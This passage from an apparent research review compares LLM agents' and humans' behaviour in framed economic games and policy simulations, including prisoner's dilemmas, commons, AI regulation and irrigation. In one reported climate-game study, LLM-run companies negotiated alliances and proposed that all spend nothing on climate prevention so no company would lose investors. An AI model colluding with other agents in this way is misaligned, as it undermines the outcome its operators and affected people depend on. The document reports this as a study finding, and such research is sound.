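Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define two framings as payoff-equivalent if they offer the same actions and payoffs under different names. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cared only about those payoffs would have the same dominant action under both framings, so GPT-4's change from 0% to 98.7% clearly violates the equilibrium prediction. The change in Stag Hunt is easier to reconcile with equilibrium analysis. The story may serve as a focal point that leads friends to expect cooperation from each other, which makes cooperation a best response.

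A model can choose consistently across framings and still play badly. GPT-3.5's choices changed least overall, but it usually defected in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting loses points whatever the other player does.

The friends framing also told the players that they were seeking a compromise, so it changed more than a name. Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 justified cooperation by the value of a long-term relationship, although the game's description ruled one out. Because friendships usually continue after a single decision, the prompt may have led the model to treat the game as repeated, even though the payoff table covered only one round.

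In another of their contexts, which is closer to the environmental policy game, two industry leaders met to make a joint commitment on environmental regulation. GPT-4 still broadly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift, as it did in the business meeting, so an environmental subject was evidently not enough to make it cooperate.

### Adding a moral reason

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave models an explicit moral reason to cooperate. They used a simulation called MoralSim to test nine models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, two players contribute to a pot that grows and is then split equally, so each earns the most in any single round by contributing nothing. They compared a neutral version with three moral contexts: reporting earnings honestly under a contract, protecting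 users' privacy, and producing a household cleaner safely.

The agents received no explicit goal, and their opponents were programs that always cooperated or always defected. All nine models cooperated more in the moral contexts. GPT-4o's average cooperation rate rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, while Qwen-3-235B's rose only from 0% to 7.9%. Cooperating lowered payoffs. GPT-4o's score fell from 79.8 to 32.3 on a scale where 0 is the worst available payoff in every round and 100 is the best.

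Most models cooperated more in the contract context, where they had promised to report earnings honestly, than in the production context, where they could protect the environment. Backmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the contract involved a business partner, while the production context involved a competitor. Equilibrium analysis can account for such motives if the analyst includes keeping a contract in the payoff. It is much less clear that a single identity term for "responsible company" could explain behavior in all three contexts.

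The researchers also wrote three paraphrases of each of two prompts to check whether phrasing mattered. Cooperation rates for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. For these two models, in the few settings tested, the moral content of the prompt affected cooperation far more than its phrasing did.

### The same content in another form

Other experiments found that superficial changes can have large effects. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tested four models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour, and stay competitive. The persona was written as ordinary sentences, a bulleted list or a table. A separate test kept the sentences but replaced the labels "cooperate" and "defect" with "cooperate fairly" and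 "exploit".

The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other. Each condition had 30 runs.

| Model | Persona from sentences to list | Persona from sentences to table | Standard to moralised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −9.0 |
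| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | +2.2 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written in sentences, almost as often when it was a table, and 23.0% of the time when it was a list. The list makes "stay strategic and competitive" a separate command, which could encourage defection, but the table contains the same command.

The list brought GPT-5.2 closer to equilibrium. The game had a known length of ten rounds. Payoff maximisers would defect in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, both players defect throughout. GPT-5.2 also earned 1.48 points less per round with the list, which left both copies worse off.

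A test against fixed opponents would not have revealed the size of these effects. Changing from sentences to a list altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four simple programs and by 75.2 points against its own copy. Changing from sentences to a table altered it by 58.9 points against the programs but only 1.2 points against its copy. Researchers therefore need to test sensitivity to wording in the simulation they intend to use.

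The moralised labels had a large effect only on GPT-5.2, whose cooperation rate rose by 19.3 points, and even that figure needs some caution. It means that the model cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard labels, but in the format test it cooperated 98.2% of the time with the same persona written in sentences. Some other part of the set-up may have differed between the two tests, or the results may vary more between batches of runs than the 30 runs suggest.

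The same experiment also shows how easily a rewording can misdescribe a game. A third set of labels described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as "riskier". But defection has the better worst-case payoff, since a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get 0. An agent that changed its behaviour might have believed the labels instead of checking the payoffs.

In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) changed a single sentence about a pre-filled answer. They tested four GPT-5 models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning switched off in the GPT models. They recorded the probability each model gave to every possible choice instead of sampling many answers.

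In one of their two games, four players each take up to 30 tokens from a shared resource. Each token is worth less as the group takes more. If a player takes x tokens and the others take y in total, that player earns

x(2.3 − 0.025(x + y)).

The group earns most if each player takes about 11.5, but each takes about 18.4 in equilibrium. The researchers tried several defaults, including 26, which matches neither amount. Qwen3.5-9B chose 26 with probability 0.27 when told that this number was pre-selected but changeable, 0.90 when told that "the system" suggested it, and zero when invited to select whatever number it preferred. Every version left the model free to choose. GPT-5.1 followed the default with probability above 0.9 in every version, while Llama almost never did.

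The default's possible role as a focal point doesn't explain this result. If a player expects the other three to take the default of 26 tokens each, 78 in total, the formula gives a best response of 7. Taking 26 is a best response only if the others take about 40 in total.

The other game suits a focal point better. Four players must together contribute 60 tokens to obtain a shared benefit, and they lose their contributions if they fall short, so a default of 15 each could help them coordinate. But the models didn't consistently follow defaults more in this game than in the resource game. GPT-5.4 often followed them in the resource game and hardly ever in this one, while Llama did the reverse. Across both games, the invitation to choose freely reduced the default's influence the most, whether the default helped or harmed the group.

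Even changing the units of the payoffs can affect how agents play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs by a constant, which leaves the strategic incentives unchanged. Cooperation shifted by up to 63.6 percentage points, in opposite directions for different models. For an ordinary noisy player, rescaling λ, the sensitivity to payoffs, would correct for this. But because the models shifted in opposite directions, a single correction is unlikely to work for all of them.

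### A water policy without payoffs

Policy simulations usually have no payoff table to hold fixed. In *Framing the commons* (Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents represented six agricultural firms in a river basin with little water in the dry season. The agents discussed the problem for four rounds and then chose a policy for the next 15 years. "Flexible use" let firms trade water and adapt as they saw fit, while "restricted use" set tighter limits to protect the river.

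The researchers ran eight discussions using five framings, all with one family of models:

| Framing | Runs | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Company experts, little guidance from the moderator | 3 | Flexible |
| Company experts, with warnings about drought and costs | 2 | Flexible |
| Company experts, with an explicit mention of the tragedy of the commons | 1 | Flexible |
| Landowners concerned with the land's long-term condition | 1 | Restricted |
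| Landowners concerned with short-term returns | 1 | Flexible |

The agents responded to the warnings, saying that firms could manage droughts by trading water, changing crops or improving efficiency. When the moderator raised the tragedy of the commons, several replied that market prices would discourage overuse. Only the long-term landowners chose the protective policy, and they chose it unanimously.

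The study had only one run for each type of landowner, so it is weak evidence about how reliable that difference is. It also tests roles more than wording. Someone who plans to keep the land for decades values the future river more than someone who plans to sell, so an ordinary economic model would give them different payoffs. The payoffs aren't stated, so an analyst can't tell whether any of the eight choices was an equilibrium.

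### What a framing effect can establish

The persona-format and default experiments are strong evidence that some LLM agents respond to how a game is described as well as to its actions and payoffs. Equilibrium analysis assumes that the description makes no difference. Adding an identity term to the payoffs can't account for this sensitivity to wording, because a manufacturer has no plausible reason to value clean production less when its persona is written in bullet points.

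An agent that follows the rules of its role, or weighs reasons in a discussion, shouldn't change its behaviour because of bullet points either, so this is not an argument for deliberation in particular.

Moral contexts, friendships and landowner roles change more than the wording because they give the agent new reasons. An analyst can often represent those reasons by changing the payoffs or extending the game over time, but the amended game must still predict new choices. MoralSim doesn't estimate, for instance, how large a gain would lead GPT-4o to break a contract.

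None of these experiments can show which framing represents a real stakeholder. GPT-4's cooperation rates of 0% and 98.7% might each be accurate for some pair of people, so averaging them might give a rate that fits nobody. The bare payoff table isn't a neutral baseline for realism either, because manufacturers and ministers rarely encounter their choices in that form. To choose between framings, a forecaster needs data on what the relevant people do in comparable situations.

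The standard is different for an AI agent that acts on someone's behalf. Its owner can specify what it should value, and then an unexplained change in its behaviour between two prompts with the same payoffs is a fault, even without human data for comparison. A trading partner could exploit this fault by presenting a business deal as a favour between friends.

Some uses require a model's choices to stay the same when only the wording changes, but this stability isn't evidence that the model behaves like the people it simulates. Qwen-3-235B hardly responded to MoralSim's moral contexts and nearly always chose the action with the higher payoff, so it would be a poor stand-in for a company director who keeps a contract at a loss.

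## Experiments with people on identity and framing

People also choose differently in games with the same payoffs. A simulation meant to predict people should therefore depart from the equilibrium of the stated payoffs in the same situations as people do, and by about as much.

### One game under two names

In 2004 the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published an experiment in which 48 male American students played a seven-round prisoner's dilemma. Some heard it called the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name, according to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which lists 11 experiments of this kind. Other students had picked the players as likely cooperators or defectors, but these reputations didn't predict who cooperated.

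The researchers found the same pattern among 40 Israeli pilot trainees, using the names Kommuna Game and Bursa Game (after the stock exchange). The trainees' flying instructors predicted that the name would make no difference, and students who hadn't played also underestimated its effect. An expert who finds a simulated stakeholder's choice plausible may be no better at predicting real stakeholders' choices than these instructors and students were at predicting the trainees'.

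Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. The two largest differences on the list came from the two smallest samples, of 48 and 40 people. Of the four experiments with more than 200 people, three found differences of 18.5, 10.7 and 8.7 points, though the 8.7-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The fourth found no significant difference. In one small experiment from 2015, people cooperated 8.9 points less in a "Community" game than in a "Banker" game. The games and names varied too much for a meaningful average, but 10 to 20 points is a safer guess than 35.

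### Whether a name changes values or expectations

A name might make people care more about each other. An analyst would then need different payoffs for each name, and the identity term would fail the rewording test. Or the name might change only what people expect others to do.

In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) designed experiments with Swedish economics students and real money to separate these explanations. Players received 50 kronor each if both cooperated and 20 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 80 and the cooperator 5. The table shows how often the 448 decision-makers cooperated.

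| Who chooses | Stock Market Game | Community Game |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, at the same time | 26.4% | 44.9% |
| One player, while a computer sets the other's move | 26.8% | 28.7% |

The researchers programmed the computer to cooperate as often as real players had under the same name. They told the students how the rate was set, but not what it was. The person assigned the computer's move received money without knowing what the game was. If the Community name had simply made people more generous, it should have raised cooperation here too.

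A follow-up with 137 decision-makers tested whether the name had no effect because nobody was watching. The passive recipient saw both the game and the other player's choice, but the name still had no significant effect. A desire to look good therefore doesn't seem to explain the original difference.

Another 272 students played the game sequentially. Second movers stated what they would do after cooperation and after defection, so they didn't have to guess the first mover's choice. This is essentially Binmore's procedure for finding payoffs, carried out under two names for the game. The name made no significant difference to either reply or to first movers' choices. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that such names affect people's beliefs rather than their preferences.

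Expectations can't matter to a player who cares only about the money, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. They can matter to someone who dislikes exploiting a cooperator. Suppose defecting against a cooperator causes guilt worth 60 kronor. Defecting is then worth 20 whether the other player cooperates (80 − 60) or defects. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth

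50p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 45p,

which exceeds 20 when p is greater than one third. A player with this level of guilt who correctly predicted the cooperation rates in the experiment would defect in the Stock Market Game, where p was 0.264, and cooperate in the Community Game, where it was 0.449. The guilt is the same in both.

A game between two such players has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. The players can use the name as a focal point to judge which one to expect. Equilibrium analysis can therefore account for the effect of a name if the analyst adds a fixed term for guilt and lets the name influence which equilibrium the players reach.

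The real players must have been more complicated than this. The computer cooperated as often as people did, so a player who was motivated by guilt and expected this should have cooperated with it too. Ellingsen and colleagues prefer a model in which people are generous only to someone who is worse off and whom they don't believe to be selfish. Players can't learn anything from a computer's move about the person who benefits from it. In this model, payoffs depend on beliefs about the other player's character, so an ordinary payoff table can't represent them.

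The test with players moving in turn could also have missed a moderate effect. It used students from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the name had raised cooperation in the simultaneous game by only 14 points, from 20.7% to 34.6%. If the second movers were evenly split, about 68 saw each name, which leaves a margin of error of up to 17 points. The experiments also took place in different years, with the financial crisis in between. The researchers call for a single study that compares both versions.

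Other work supports the explanation based on beliefs. *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2020) reports the result described in its title. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no choice, so the first person has no one else's behavior to predict. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions in a "Wall Street" game than in a "Community" game, the opposite of Liberman's result, but that difference also disappeared after the analysis controlled for beliefs.

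*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports a Zurich experiment with 188 people. Over ten rounds, people contributed more to a shared pot in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game. The name didn't change how much they said they would give in response to each possible average contribution by others, which again suggests that it affected what they expected others to give. But a separate measure of how much people valued others' payoffs predicted contributions best in the Community Game, while people in the Wall Street Game seemed to disregard those preferences. So a name may also change how much people's existing values affect their choices.

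The same test would be cheap to run on LLM agents, such as GPT-4, using Lorè and Heydari's business and friends stories. If the difference in cooperation between the stories vanished once the agent knew the other player's move, equilibrium analysis could explain it in the same way. If the difference remained, the story would have changed the agent's goal or the rule it followed.

### Belonging to a group

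Experiments on group membership are closer to the environmental policy game than experiments that change a game's name, because group membership, like a persona, describes the person rather than the situation. However, the groups in these experiments are usually artificial.

Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, recruited 566 people, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version of the experiment, they grouped participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Members of each group used an online chat to help one another identify the painters of two more pictures. Participants then divided tokens worth real money between two other people. When one recipient came from each group, participants gave more to the member of their own group, by 32% to 38% of the total.

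Participants then played two-person games, 24 in all across the sessions, in which helping or punishing the other person was often costly. The researchers assumed that a player values a weighted average of the two payoffs and estimated the weights with the logit formula. The weight on the other person's payoff depended on who was ahead:

| Other person | Weight when the player is ahead | Weight when the player is behind |
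|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.474 | −0.008 |
| Other group | 0.323 | −0.112 |
| No groups (separate sessions) | 0.427 | −0.049 |

A player who is ahead, and stays ahead, gains from giving up $1 if the other person receives more than (1 − w)/w dollars, where w is the weight the player puts on the other person's payoff. This threshold is about $1.11 for someone in the same group, $2.10 for someone in the other group, and $1.34 when there are no groups. Dividing people into groups therefore seems to have reduced generosity to outsiders more than it increased generosity to insiders. Players were also about 19 percentage points more likely to reward good behaviour, and 13 points less likely to punish bad behaviour, when the other person was in their own group.

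Expectations about the other person's next move can't explain these differences, because the estimates use only the choices of the player who determined the final payoffs. Group membership evidently changed preferences. This helps anyone who wants to add an identity term to the payoffs, since one set of weights describes choices in many games. The right term here is a weight on the other person's payoff that varies with who is ahead, rather than a fixed bonus for an action.

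Weaker group identities may have no effect on behaviour. *Individual Behavior and Group Membership* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2007) tested group membership in the prisoner's dilemma and in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Sorting people into groups did not alone change their behaviour, but membership mattered when a player's own group watched the decisions or shared in the payoff. Sharing the payoff changes the stated game, so only the audience result is clean evidence of an identity effect.

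Guala, Mittone and Ploner (2013), in *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations*, found that group identity consistently increased cooperation only when the players' membership was common knowledge. This suggests that group identity works at least partly through what players expect of each other, because kindness to fellow members shouldn't depend on whether the other player knows about the membership. In a policy simulation, an agent's persona is usually private, so an analyst who wants to reproduce this effect also has to tell the agents who the others are.

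People also differ in how much they favour their own group. Kranton, Pease and colleagues (2018), in *Groupy and Not Groupy Behavior*, had each participant divide income among members of arbitrary groups and, separately, of political groups. Many favoured their own side in both settings, which suggests that they responded to the division itself rather than to what the group stood for. Others showed no bias in either setting, and 34% had the same social preferences toward both sides. Participants were biased on average, but giving every simulated citizen that average bias would misrepresent both kinds of people.

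### Bankers reminded of their profession

Real stakeholders have had years to absorb their roles. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal studied this in 2014 with 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. The researchers first asked some of them about their professional background and others about matters unrelated to work. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and could win up to $200 based on the results they reported.

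Employees not reminded of their profession reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected by chance, while those reminded of it reported winning 58.2%. The difference is about two thirds of a toss per person, or roughly $13, and the researchers estimated that 26% of the reminded employees had cheated. Employees in core units such as private banking were more dishonest than support staff, but the reminder affected both groups about equally.

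Others soon disputed the finding. The researchers had also tested 80 employees from other banks, for a full sample of 208 bank employees (Chicago Booth Review, 2015). Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argues that the data allow a different interpretation, and Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, also criticises the paper. In 2019 Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo reported that the same kind of reminder did not significantly increase dishonesty among bank employees in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific. The effect may be real at one bank and absent at others, but the evidence does not support a general rule about how bankers behave when they think of themselves as bankers.

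A player who cares only about money should report ten wins. If the original result holds, being reminded of their profession moved bankers slightly closer to that, so a business role needn't pull people away from profit. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game, by contrast, the persona of a profit-minded industrialist accompanied greener choices.

### People and models in one climate game

Most comparisons between models and people rely on separate experiments. *Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) put both into the same game. Over ten rounds, each representing a decade, three companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk. Every company loses capital in a climate disaster, but each has an incentive to let the others pay for prevention. Five investors choose which companies to fund, partly based on a published sustainability score.

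The study compared several kinds of decision-maker:

- LLM agents running on GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025.
- Profit-driven agents that learned by trial and error to maximise their own returns.
- A central planner, trained in the same way, that controlled all the companies' capital and maximised total profit.
- Three people from the United States and China, all with a higher education, who played the game once.

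The LLM agents spent much more on prevention than the profit-driven agents did, and more than even the planner did. The people also overspent, and their choices were closer to the LLM agents' than to the profit-driven agents'.

Concern for the other companies' profits can't explain why an agent would spend more than the planner, because the planner already maximises the companies' combined profit. An agent that spends more must value something else, such as the climate itself, or have miscalculated. The study found some evidence of both. Giving the models a table of costs and benefits reduced their spending, as did removing all mention of the climate while keeping the financial payoffs the same. Neither change brought spending down to the planner's level.

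The prompt may also have contributed. Each agent's goal was to maximise its company's long-term capital growth, but its role was Chief Sustainability Officer, a title that suggests a duty to spend on prevention. An agent with the same payoffs but the title of finance director might have spent less.

Three people played the game once, which gives only one observation of a group, and the researchers call this part of the study preliminary. Investment also worked differently in the human game, because the researchers reused the investments from one randomly chosen earlier run with LLM investors. In each round, the company with the highest sustainability score received what the top-scoring company had received in that round of the earlier run, and so on down the ranking. The human players could therefore gain funding only by changing rank, not by persuading investors to put more into the sector.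 The comparison supports the claim that people and models both depart from selfish profit-seeking in this game, but not that they do so by the same amount or for the same reasons.

When the companies played by LLMs could negotiate, they spent less on prevention. More than half of their dialogue was about building alliances, and some companies proposed that everyone spend nothing so that nobody would lose investors. The human players weren't allowed to talk, so it is unknown whether they would have colluded too.

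The study also gave ten LLM investors motives in proportions taken from a survey of more than 2,000 Vanguard customers, 48% of whom saw no reason to invest sustainably. The LLM investors with that attitude held the lowest-scoring portfolios, as in the real data, but this is a modest success because the prompts had told them their attitude. The differences among the other three types were not statistically significant. The companies responded to the uninterested investors by spending less on prevention, and with GPT-4.1 they spent less than the profit-driven agents. The tendency to overspend therefore depended on the companies' investors.

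### Direction, size and variety

People and models are most clearly similar in the direction their behavior shifts, since a cooperative setting usually makes both cooperate more. Neither reliably chooses the selfish equilibrium when it would hurt others. Christoph Engel, Max Grossmann and Axel Ockenfels found further support for this similarity by having language models play prisoner's dilemmas under different framings. When models played each other, the framing effects were strong and similar to those expected from human experiments. When they played against people, the effects were weaker and qualitatively different, so a match in one setting doesn't guarantee a match in another.

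Framing effects often differ in size between people and language models. Changing the name of a game moved Ellingsen's students by 18.5 points, while a friendly story moved GPT-4 by 98.7. Some of the gap is due to the story being a stronger manipulation than a name. GPT-3.5 shifted by 23.6 points under the same stories, which is much closer to the students' result, but it usually defected in Prisoner's Delight, which suggests that it may not have understood the games.

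Group favouritism allows a closer comparison, because people and models did nearly the same task. Chen and Li's participants gave their own group's member an extra 32% to 38% of the tokens when giving cost them nothing. In Chen's 2026 experiment, a group label widened the gap between the two groups' shares by about 60% of the total in the typical OpenAI model that showed an effect, even though the label was arbitrary and the agents had not chatted with each other. Older models therefore exaggerated this human tendency, while the newest showed almost no favouritism. In both people and models, a bare label has a weaker effect or none when acting on it is costly.

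Sensitivity to layout does not resemble human behaviour in either respect. GPT-5.2 cooperated 75 points less with its own copy when its persona was written as a bulleted list instead of sentences. None of the human experiments described here changed layout alone, but people in Ellingsen's sequential game barely responded even to a meaningful name for the game once they knew the other player's move. Bullet points probably would not affect people four times as much as the name did in the original game.

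Models' answers also vary less than people's do. In Ellingsen's experiment, some people cooperated and others defected under both names, whereas GPT-4 switched from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. SimBench, a benchmark that Tiancheng Hu and colleagues released in 2025, compares the spread of models' answers with the spread of people's across 20 datasets. The best model it tested scored 40.8 out of 100. Training models to follow instructions may be partly responsible, because it improved the match on questions where most people agree but worsened it where people disagree. People mostly disagree on policy disputes, so an agent that gives a sensible typical answer for "the citizen" can still be a poor substitute for a population of citizens.

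## Policy simulations compared with equilibrium predictions

Some policy simulations have payoffs explicit enough for an analyst to work out the equilibrium and compare it with what the LLM agents did. These simulations cover AI regulation, irrigation, fishing and the choice of leaders.

### Users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled AI regulation as a game with three players. A user decides whether to trust an AI system, which here means adopting it. A developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave the same game to agents running on GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The payoffs work as follows:

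- A user who adopts the system gets 4 if the developer complied. If the developer broke the rules, the user gets 0.8 in one version, where unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, and −0.4 in another, where it is harmful. A user who doesn't adopt gets 0.
- A developer earns 4 if the user adopts. Complying costs 0.5 either way. A developer that breaks the rules loses 1.5 if the user adopts and the regulator enforces.
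- A regulator receives 4 in funding if the user adopts. Enforcement costs 0.5 in a cheap version and 5 in an expensive one. Punishing an offender costs another 0.5, and the government may pay a reward for catching one.

The user can also trust conditionally, adopting the AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing. The table shows the payoffs for conditional trust when enforcement is cheap, unsafe AI is harmful and there is no reward.

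| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional trust | Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Conditional trust | Complies | Lenient | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional trust | Breaks rules | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Conditional trust | Breaks rules | Lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No trust | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
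| No trust | Complies | Lenient | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| No trust | Breaks rules | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No trust | Breaks rules | Lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is a Nash equilibrium because each player would lose by switching alone. The user's payoff would fall from 4 to 0, the developer's from 3.5 to 2.5 and the regulator's from 3.5 to 0. The bottom row is also an equilibrium. The developer or the regulator would lose 0.5 by switching alone, and the user would neither gain nor lose, because conditional trust has no effect while the regulator is lenient. In each of the other six rows, at least one player would gain by switching alone.

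Alalawi and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to predict which equilibrium emerges. They simulated 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators who tend to copy others in the same role with higher payoffs and occasionally try something at random. With cheap enforcement and conditional trust, these populations reach the cooperative equilibrium. The table suggests why. From the bottom row, users can drift into conditional trust without lowering their payoff. A regulator then gains 3 by enforcing, after which a developer gains 1 by complying. In the top row, any change lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by at least 1.

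Expensive enforcement removes the cooperative equilibrium, because the regulator would spend 5 to receive 4. Unconditional trust also removes it, even when enforcement is cheap. The regulator then gets its funding whether or not it enforces, so without a reward it is always better off being lenient, and the developer breaks the rules. Heavier fines don't change this, because the regulator doesn't impose them.

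Rewarding the regulator for catching offenders can make compliance depend on the reward and not on the fine, which an official might not expect. Suppose the enforcement cost is low, unsafe AI is still useful, trust is unconditional and the reward is 2. The user always adopts. The developer is indifferent between complying and breaking the rules when the expected fine equals the cost of compliance, so the regulator enforces with probability 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The regulator is indifferent when the expected net reward, 1.5 times the probability of an offence, equals the enforcement cost of 0.5, so the developer complies with probability 2/3. Doubling the fine would halve the enforcement rate but leave compliance at 2/3. Raising the reward to 3.5 would increase compliance to 5/6.

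### What GPT-4o and Mistral Large did

The table compares the evolutionary predictions with one-round play by the two models.

| Trust and enforcement cost | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, cheap | Users adopt unsafe AI if it is still useful, with some enforcement at high rewards; otherwise no adoption | Mostly no trust, with some full cooperation at medium rewards if unsafe AI is useful | Similar to GPT-4o |
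| Unconditional, expensive | Users adopt unsafe AI if it is still useful; otherwise no adoption | Mostly no trust | Mostly full cooperation |
| Conditional, cheap | Full cooperation | Mostly as predicted | No trust, compliance or enforcement |
| Conditional, expensive | Mostly no cooperation | More cooperation than predicted | Mostly as predicted |

With conditional trust, each model matched the evolutionary prediction at only one of the two enforcement costs. At the lower cost, the game has two equilibria, and GPT-4o leaned toward one and Mistral toward the other. Mistral's result therefore contradicts the evolutionary prediction but is compatible with Nash equilibrium.

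GPT-4o's distrust in the unconditional games is harder to reconcile with equilibrium analysis. When unsafe AI is still useful, adopting it gives the user a payoff of at least 0.8 and refusing gives 0, so adopting is the dominant strategy. GPT-4o agents in the user role still mostly refused when enforcement was expensive, and wrong guesses about the other players can't explain that. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combined the payoffs with attitudes from their training data, such as public distrust of AI. Replacing "user", "developer" and "regulator" with neutral labels would be one way to test this.

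The researchers also had the same three agents play ten rounds, which tends to increase cooperation in other games. With GPT-4o, however, the developer and regulator agents started out cooperative and became less so, while users' trust stayed low. GPT-4o's results moved closer to the single-round predictions. With Mistral, cooperation fell after the first rounds and then recovered, and full cooperation was the most common outcome. A single-round prediction is the wrong standard for either result, because repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium.

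Finally, Buscemi and colleagues gave one agent at a time a personality in the game shown in the payoff table. The user could be risk-averse or risk-taking, the developer aggressive or cooperative, and the regulator lenient or strict. Most combinations ended with no trust, no compliance and no enforcement in both models. For GPT-4o, this was a move from one equilibrium toward the other. Personas may therefore affect equilibrium selection in this game, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad's scenarios couldn't show. But some of the personalities nearly specified the action. For example, the risk-averse user's prompt described it as rejecting new AI systems to avoid uncertainty.

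### Later work on AI races

GPT-4o and Mistral Large are now old models, and follow-up research has moved to other games. *Trust or Check?* (2026) extends the theory to users who decide how often to monitor a developer, but it does not use LLM agents. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues tested seven models as companies in a race to develop AI. Two of these researchers had also worked on the regulation game.

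In each round of the race, a company advances 1 step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. Unsafe development also pays more in that round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader wins a prize of 100, which the companies split if they tie. But a winner can lose everything it has earned. The probability of this loss is the share of rounds in which it developed unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

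The evolutionary benchmark compares four strategies. The most common strategy at 10% risk is to develop unsafely throughout. At 60%, the most common is to start unsafely and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it is to start safely and then copy the rival. The benchmark leaves out other strategies that can do well. For example, in a nine-round race against a rival that always develops safely, a company that develops unsafely once wins 110.4 points. Even at 90% maximum risk, it has a 10% chance of losing them, so it expects about 99 points, compared with 59 from a tie.

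Before interpreting the models' choices, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game. Models could recall the rules well and still fail to track the state of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe development responded differently to risk, to the rival's last move and to being ahead. Buscemi and colleagues don't report a comparable check of understanding, so some of their agents may have misread the payoffs rather than knowingly chosen against them.

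The benchmark didn't clearly predict human behavior either. In the human experiment that the race reproduces, a planned comparison found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% conditions. Pham and colleagues also cite *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, which found in 10,000 ten-round games that cooperation could move in the opposite direction from the one an evolutionary benchmark predicted.

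### Irrigation on the Amu Darya

*LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine farming households over 100 years along the Amu Darya, a Central Asian river whose farmers compete for irrigation water. Each year, every household decides how many fields to irrigate, from 0 to 10. Upstream households get water first, and downstream households get first access to the fish in a lake at the river's end. Heavy irrigation destroys the fishery by depriving the lake of water.

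A full payoff table for one year would need 11⁹ rows, or more than two billion. Empirical game-theoretic analysis avoids this by combining a simulation with a set of smaller games. In this study it had four steps:

1. **Extract the game.** A language model, DeepSeek-V3, read a structured description of the river system and identified the strategic situations in it. The researchers kept two: a game over water between each pair of neighbours, and a game over fish among all the households.
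2. **Estimate the payoffs.** Analysts often do this by running the simulation with many combinations of strategies and recording what each player earns. Here, the designer wrote a payoff formula that uses each year's simulated budgets and water supply.
3. **Solve for equilibrium.** A program called Gambit computed a Nash equilibrium for each pair of neighbours. Households in the middle of the river belong to two pairs, so the simulation chose one of their two answers at random.
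4. **Feed the result back.** The chosen numbers of fields went into the ecological simulation, which updated the river, crops, fish and budgets for the next year's games.

A household's payoff in the water game is

f·y + F − (f·c + κ) − τ(s + s′)s,

where f is the number of fields it actually irrigates, y the yield per field, F its fishing income, c the cost of irrigating a field and κ its fixed living costs. The household plans to irrigate s fields and its neighbour plans s′. It can't irrigate more fields than it can afford or than the available water allows, and yields fall if the two neighbours irrigate too much between them.

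The last term is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. At a rate τ of 0.25, two neighbours who each plan ten fields pay 0.25 × 20 × 10 = 50 each. If they each plan two fields, they each pay only 2.

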